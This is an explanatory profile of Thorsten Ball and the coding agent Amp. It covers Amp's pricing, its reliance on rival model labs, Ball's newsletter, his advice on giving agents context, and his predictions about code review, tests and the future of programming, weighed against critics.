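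Four days later the team released boxes, small computers that stay on and run finished applications, with prices starting at $18 for 30 days. Ball presented them in the launch video. On 12 November the team added a model selector. Users had asked for one for so long that Amp's *Frequently Ignored Feedback*, a page about requests the team intentionally doesn't act on, had an entry explaining why they couldn't have it.

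### Can Amp afford to depend on its rivals?

When Amp became a separate company, its price was one of the main complaints on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In a copy of the thread on frontpage, one commenter said they had tried Amp three times, spending $5, $10 and $20, and each time the money ran out before they could judge the product. Others thought Amp was worth paying for. One, whose employer paid, said each member of the team used more than $1,000 of Amp a month.

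Nobody identifiable from Amp replied in the thread, but the company has since changed its pricing several times. It already had a free version with ads, and in January 2026 it raised the allowance to $10 a day for any mode. In March it dropped the ads. By Amp's own figure, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of more than $10 million a year, but they no longer paid for enough use of the best models, according to Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In July Amp introduced subscriptions and let users link a ChatGPT plan to cover OpenAI's models. According to *Information overload*, this removed most of the usage costs. Since September, Amp has been free for people who use their own computers and model accounts.

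This helps a lot with users' bills but less with the other complaint, that Amp has no model of its own. Commenters asked what Amp was selling besides prompts, and pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI can train their models to work well with their own coding agents. Ball had made a related point in Amp's *Episode 5*, a podcast from May 2025, saying that tools work better when they match the ones a model was trained with. But he added that the big labs also have an incentive to make their models work with other companies' tools.

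The labs can also decide who gets a discount. In *Joy and Curiosity 69*, from January 2026, Ball recalled that Amp had been told in mid-2025 not to use Claude Code subscriptions, which were reserved for Anthropic's own agent. Amp didn't support Claude plans for all users until 10 October 2026.

The team's best answer is that it can switch suppliers. In July it replaced the default model overnight and reported that nobody complained. Slack also argues that Amp's advantage is removing obsolete features faster than anyone else. That may be true, but a rival could do the same, and Ball had already said in his tutorial that there was no secret.

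Outside figures suggest Amp is still small. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, ranks it 19th of 47 and counts about 93,000 downloads a week from npm, a site that distributes software packages. It also estimates that Amp signed 6,901 public code changes in the week ending 8 November. These counts miss private code, so they could greatly understate Amp's use by companies. One such company is the Australian bank Westpac. According to AI Engineer's *Amp*, a team from Amp is to work alongside the bank's engineers in Sydney.

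## What is Register Spill, and what does Ball say about the future of programming?

Ball has written the newsletter *Register Spill* since April 2023. At first he set a timer for 60 minutes every Sunday, wrote about whatever was on his mind and published it when the timer rang, with little editing. In *What is Register Spill?*, he describes these pieces as less than a blog post but slightly more than a bunch of tweets. He aimed for ten issues because he wasn't sure he could keep going much longer than that.

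Ball's newsletter, Register Spill, takes its name from a compiler term. A processor does most of its arithmetic on values in registers, a small set of very fast storage slots, and the compiler decides which value goes in which register. If a calculation needs 17 values at once and there are only 16 registers, the compiler has to "spill" one to ordinary memory and fetch it again later. Ball uses the newsletter for thoughts he can't keep in his head.

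### From essays to links

In 2024 Ball added an experimental section called Joy & Curiosity to the end of an issue, for things he had found interesting that week. On 7 September he sent out an issue containing only that section. In *Joy & Curiosity #6*, Ball (2024) explains that he wanted time for other side projects, enjoyed collecting links, and thought his writing might improve without a weekly deadline.

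One link in that issue was about Apple's machines for updating iPhones that are still in their boxes. Another was an old essay by Joel Spolsky on why programmers should never rewrite a big program from scratch. Spolsky thinks programmers are architects at heart who want to bulldoze the site and build something grand. Ball protested that he loved incremental renovation.

Ball meant to try the format for a while and still uses it. He published 88 more link issues in the next 100 weeks, and the series had reached number 100 by late 2026. He says the newsletter has thousands of subscribers. He still publishes occasional essays, including two internal notes to the Amp team in June and July 2026. By August, these notes had 86 and 51 likes, while the ten latest link issues had 12 to 26 each.

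### Two days of AI in 2024

While he was at Zed, Ball still wrote most of his code himself. In *How I Use AI*, he logs a little over two days of work, with times. At 6:30 one morning he asks ChatGPT about an oddity in his command-line shell. Later that day he looks into a complaint that Zed can't create links to code hosted on Bitbucket.

Ball typed the outlines of three tests and told Zed's built-in assistant to "fix these tests". The assistant filled them in to check that Bitbucket was *not* supported, which was true at the time. He tried again with a comment explaining that the tests should describe how Zed should behave once it supported Bitbucket, and the assistant got them right. Then he asked for the code to make them pass, but it was wrong, so he wrote it himself. Half an hour later he asked ChatGPT for a Unix command, didn't get the one he wanted, and used no more AI that day.

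Ball compared AI to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He had no strong opinion on whether it was "Unquestionably Good or Unquestionably Bad", but he had stronger opinions about people who ignored it. *They all use it* (Ball, 2024) describes an engineer he met at a conference who had tried AI once, got a wrong answer and stopped. Ball could understand someone finding AI over-hyped, too expensive or useless for their work, but not someone who wasn't curious about it. He listed seven well-known programmers who were using AI or working on it, and conceded that this was an appeal to authority.

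A later post begins, "AI will change programming. I'm convinced of it now." It is undated, but Ball mentions DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025, so he probably wrote it around the time he left Zed. Claude had just written him 219 lines of Rust, and a 75-line Python script that worked on the first try. He admitted that AI still didn't work for him in many contexts. But some kinds of code now took very little effort to write, and he thought this would change programming, as compilers and version control had, even if AI stopped improving that day.

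Ball didn't yet claim to know how. Most of the post is a list of questions, such as whether programmers would one day store prompts instead of code, and whether projects would include a file that explains the code to language models.

### The 99% figure

By the summer of 2026 Ball had largely stopped writing code by hand. On 29 July he gave a talk in Boston at Laracon US, a conference for users of the web framework Laravel. In *Think Harder*, Ball (2026) told the audience that AI had written 99% of Amp. When he had asked his colleagues two weeks earlier how much of their code they still wrote themselves, one guessed 10% and then withdrew the guess.

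The figure is therefore the team's estimate, and Ball used it to argue that a complex product written by AI needn't be "slop". It is believable for a company whose product writes code, but it measures only who typed the code. Ball did a good part of the design himself in one of his examples, the prompt for a feature that lets Amp run unattended on several machines. He pointed the agent to three folders and three files, then specified how the feature should start, which approaches to avoid, and what should happen when it shut down.

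After the talk, the host asked how Ball could know what was going on in a program he hadn't written. Ball answered that a programmer has to know which parts are "load-bearing". In Amp these include the protocol that connects its components and the rules for what happens when something goes to sleep or wakes up. The team wrote those rules down, had the agent check its work against them, reviewed the code, and watched "like a hawk" whenever the agent changed it. They reviewed less towards the edges of the program, and Ball said he didn't really care about the CSS, the code that controls how web pages look.

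### Where is the information supposed to come from?

This was the one question Ball wanted his audience to remember. When he writes a prompt, he tries to work out what information the model lacks, and he uses no special framework or magic keyword.

Suppose the whole prompt is "fix the bug with the upload". The model can draw on its training data and its context window. The training data covers much of the public internet but not an upload that failed yesterday in a private project. The context window at this point holds the model's general instructions, descriptions of its tools and the prompt itself, none of which identify the bug. A colleague would ask, "What bug?", but Ball said a model will cheerfully agree to fix the bug and then fix whatever it thinks the bug is.

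He asked the audience to imagine that someone snatches a very experienced engineer off the street, puts a hood over their head and drives them away. When the hood comes off, the engineer is in a room with a computer showing an unfamiliar program, and someone hands them a note with those same few words. The engineer's experience doesn't help them work out which bug the note refers to.

The text of one of Ball's own prompts was nearly as vague. He asked the agent to "make it so that we read both directories" without naming them. But he attached a screenshot of a customer's question about why Amp didn't read two particular folders of skills (reusable instructions for agents). The screenshot made the request clear because it included the folders' names and a reference to a related GitHub issue, which the agent could look up on the web. Ball says the prompt took him about 30 seconds to write,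 and that 90% of his prompts include screenshots.

Existing code can also show an agent what correct behavior looks like. Amp's command-line program handled queued messages properly, but its website didn't. Ball told the agent to study the command-line version, which he called the "gold standard", before asking it to fix the website. If he had only reported that the website was broken, the agent would have had to guess how it should work.

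His favourite method is to store the information in the project's AGENTS.md files, which coding agents read automatically. Amp's files explain how to start the development server and how to display one part of the interface by itself. So when Ball wanted to improve a menu, he asked the agent for the change and a screenshot, and 15 minutes later it had finished and sent back two screenshots. AGENTS.md is very close to the file he had wondered about in early 2025.

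The advice is sensible and would work just as well for instructions to a person. But although Ball looked through his last 2,000 prompts while preparing the talk, he showed none that had failed, so the audience couldn't tell how often an agent goes wrong even when it has the information.

### Sixteen predictions

On 19 September 2026, Ball posted a list of predictions on his blog, *What I believe about the future of software development* (Ball, 2026), to record what he believed that month. An earlier version had spread widely on X. He says some of the predictions are just observations of what companies like Amp already do.

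Ball's main prediction is that writing code will disappear as a craft. "Yes, there are still Italian shoe makers around," he writes. "But look at your feet." He expects building software to matter more than ever, though, by which he means knowing which business problems software can solve, how other products solved them, when to ship and how to get feedback. Most bugs, he predicts, will then come from people asking for the wrong thing.

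Ball makes several other predictions based on code becoming easy to produce. He expects companies to stop dividing the work between product managers, designers and engineers. He thinks people will stop using the terminal, where programmers type commands, though he says he loves it. Menus and settings screens exist largely because software can't determine what people want, so he expects models to generate much simpler interfaces on the fly. He also thinks start-ups that copy Google's practices will look even sillier than before. In September 2024, he had already wondered whether that habit was ending.

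The harms Ball mentions in the sixteen predictions are economic. He expects that for the next few years, people who can't afford enough tokens will be "playing second league", as people without a personal computer were in the 1980s. He also expects that engineers who merely pass tickets to an agent and report back will no longer be valuable. None of the predictions is about AI safety or the risk of losing control of AI.

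Ball expects new software to take a generation to replace the old. He thinks some people will still have jobs writing code in ten years, but he asks whether the reader would want one.

Ball also has a commercial interest in these views. His company sells a coding agent and the remote computers it runs on, so it gains if programmers believe they must "get to the tokens". He also doubts that people will want cheaper models, since smarter ones make fewer mistakes. But he has believed for some time that programming was changing fundamentally, and went back to Sourcegraph because of it, so his business may follow from his opinions as much as the other way round.

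### Is code review dead?

Ball writes that code review is "already dead". He expects people to be unable to find a bug in a model's code in any reasonable time, so they will review how a system fits together and stop reading pull requests line by line. Seven weeks earlier, he had told Laracon that his own team still reviewed its critical code, which is hard to reconcile with this claim. Perhaps he meant only that review is dead for most code.

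Ball has some support from Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, who argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now good enough to make traditional human review unnecessary. In another article, posted on X in 2026, Ball asks why anyone should wait for a person when five agents can review a change in parallel, according to Code Mala Tang's summary, *12 Bold Assertions on How AI Is Redefining Software*.

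Addy Osmani, a software engineer and author, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now", because the hard part of the job has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. He adds that a solo developer with no users needs a very different approach from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application.

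In another post, Osmani cites figures showing that as teams use more AI, their pull requests add about 18% more code, incidents per pull request rise by about 24%, and the rate at which changes fail rises by about 30%. Much of the rise in incidents may be due to larger pull requests, since these figures imply only about 5% more incidents per added line. The figures also don't show that more careful human review would have caught the faults, since people presumably reviewed much of this code already. They are evidence against the idea that AI has made changes safer so far, although they may not cover the newest models. Ball wrote in issue 99 of his newsletter that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked a change that benchmark scores didn't capture.

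A better objection is that review was never mainly about bugs. In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026), a well-known writer on software design, agrees that people should see review as a way to steer the code in a good direction and to communicate with others who work on it, rather than as a way to catch bugs. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, makes a similar point in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Ronacher says a team needs a common understanding of what its concepts mean and why the system has the shape it does, and that some of this comes from having to explain a change to somebody else. He grants that much, but not all, of the resulting delay was waste.

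This objection holds even if models improve. An agent could write a flawless change to a company's billing system while two engineers still disagree about what counts as a customer. Ball's team writes its rules down so that agents can check them, which helps, but Ronacher argues that teams rarely write such things down in one place.

### Tests and good code

Ball is more careful about unit tests, the automatic checks programmers write for individual pieces of code, saying only that they "might" die. He asks why anyone would keep training wheels if they never fall over. As evidence, he cites 900 lines of C that models wrote him for an Arduino, a small hobbyist computer. The code compiled without an error and ran perfectly.

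That is impressive, but tests also protect a program against later changes, which can break code that worked perfectly on its first run. *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), which the software consultancy Thoughtworks wrote after a June retreat for senior people in the industry, recommends more testing. Attendees concluded in session after session that agents can produce code far faster than any team can come to trust it. Thoughtworks agrees with Ball that manual review doesn't guarantee quality. It suggests mutation testing, among other remedies, in which a tool deliberately adds bugs to the code to check whether the tests catch them.

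Ball also writes that there is "no proof" that good code will matter in the future. He reasons that "good" mostly means easy for people to work with, and people won't be changing most code. This is convincing for rules about line length but less so for other qualities. For example, an agent changing a pricing rule that appears in twelve places must find all twelve. In early 2025, Ball asked whether programmers would choose longer, clearer function names because models understood them better, which would make at least one feature of good code useful to models too.

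Mathias Verraes, a software design consultant who attended the retreat, takes a position in between. In *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, Verraes (2026) says that code quality probably still matters but that AI can take care of it. He advises companies to build systems that people could take over again if relying on AI went wrong.

### Knowing what to build

The prediction that knowing what to build will matter more has the widest support. Verraes expects people to continue doing high-level design, with AI assisting. Manrubia, another programmer, sees most of the work of writing code fading away "in front of my eyes", but expects people to keep directing the overall design for the foreseeable future.

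Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat warned that if senior engineers work only with agents, junior engineers lose the hands-on practice through which people have usually developed their judgment. Ball got plenty of that practice by building web applications for years and by writing a parser to learn how parsers work. He doesn't explain how someone starting today would learn what to ask for.
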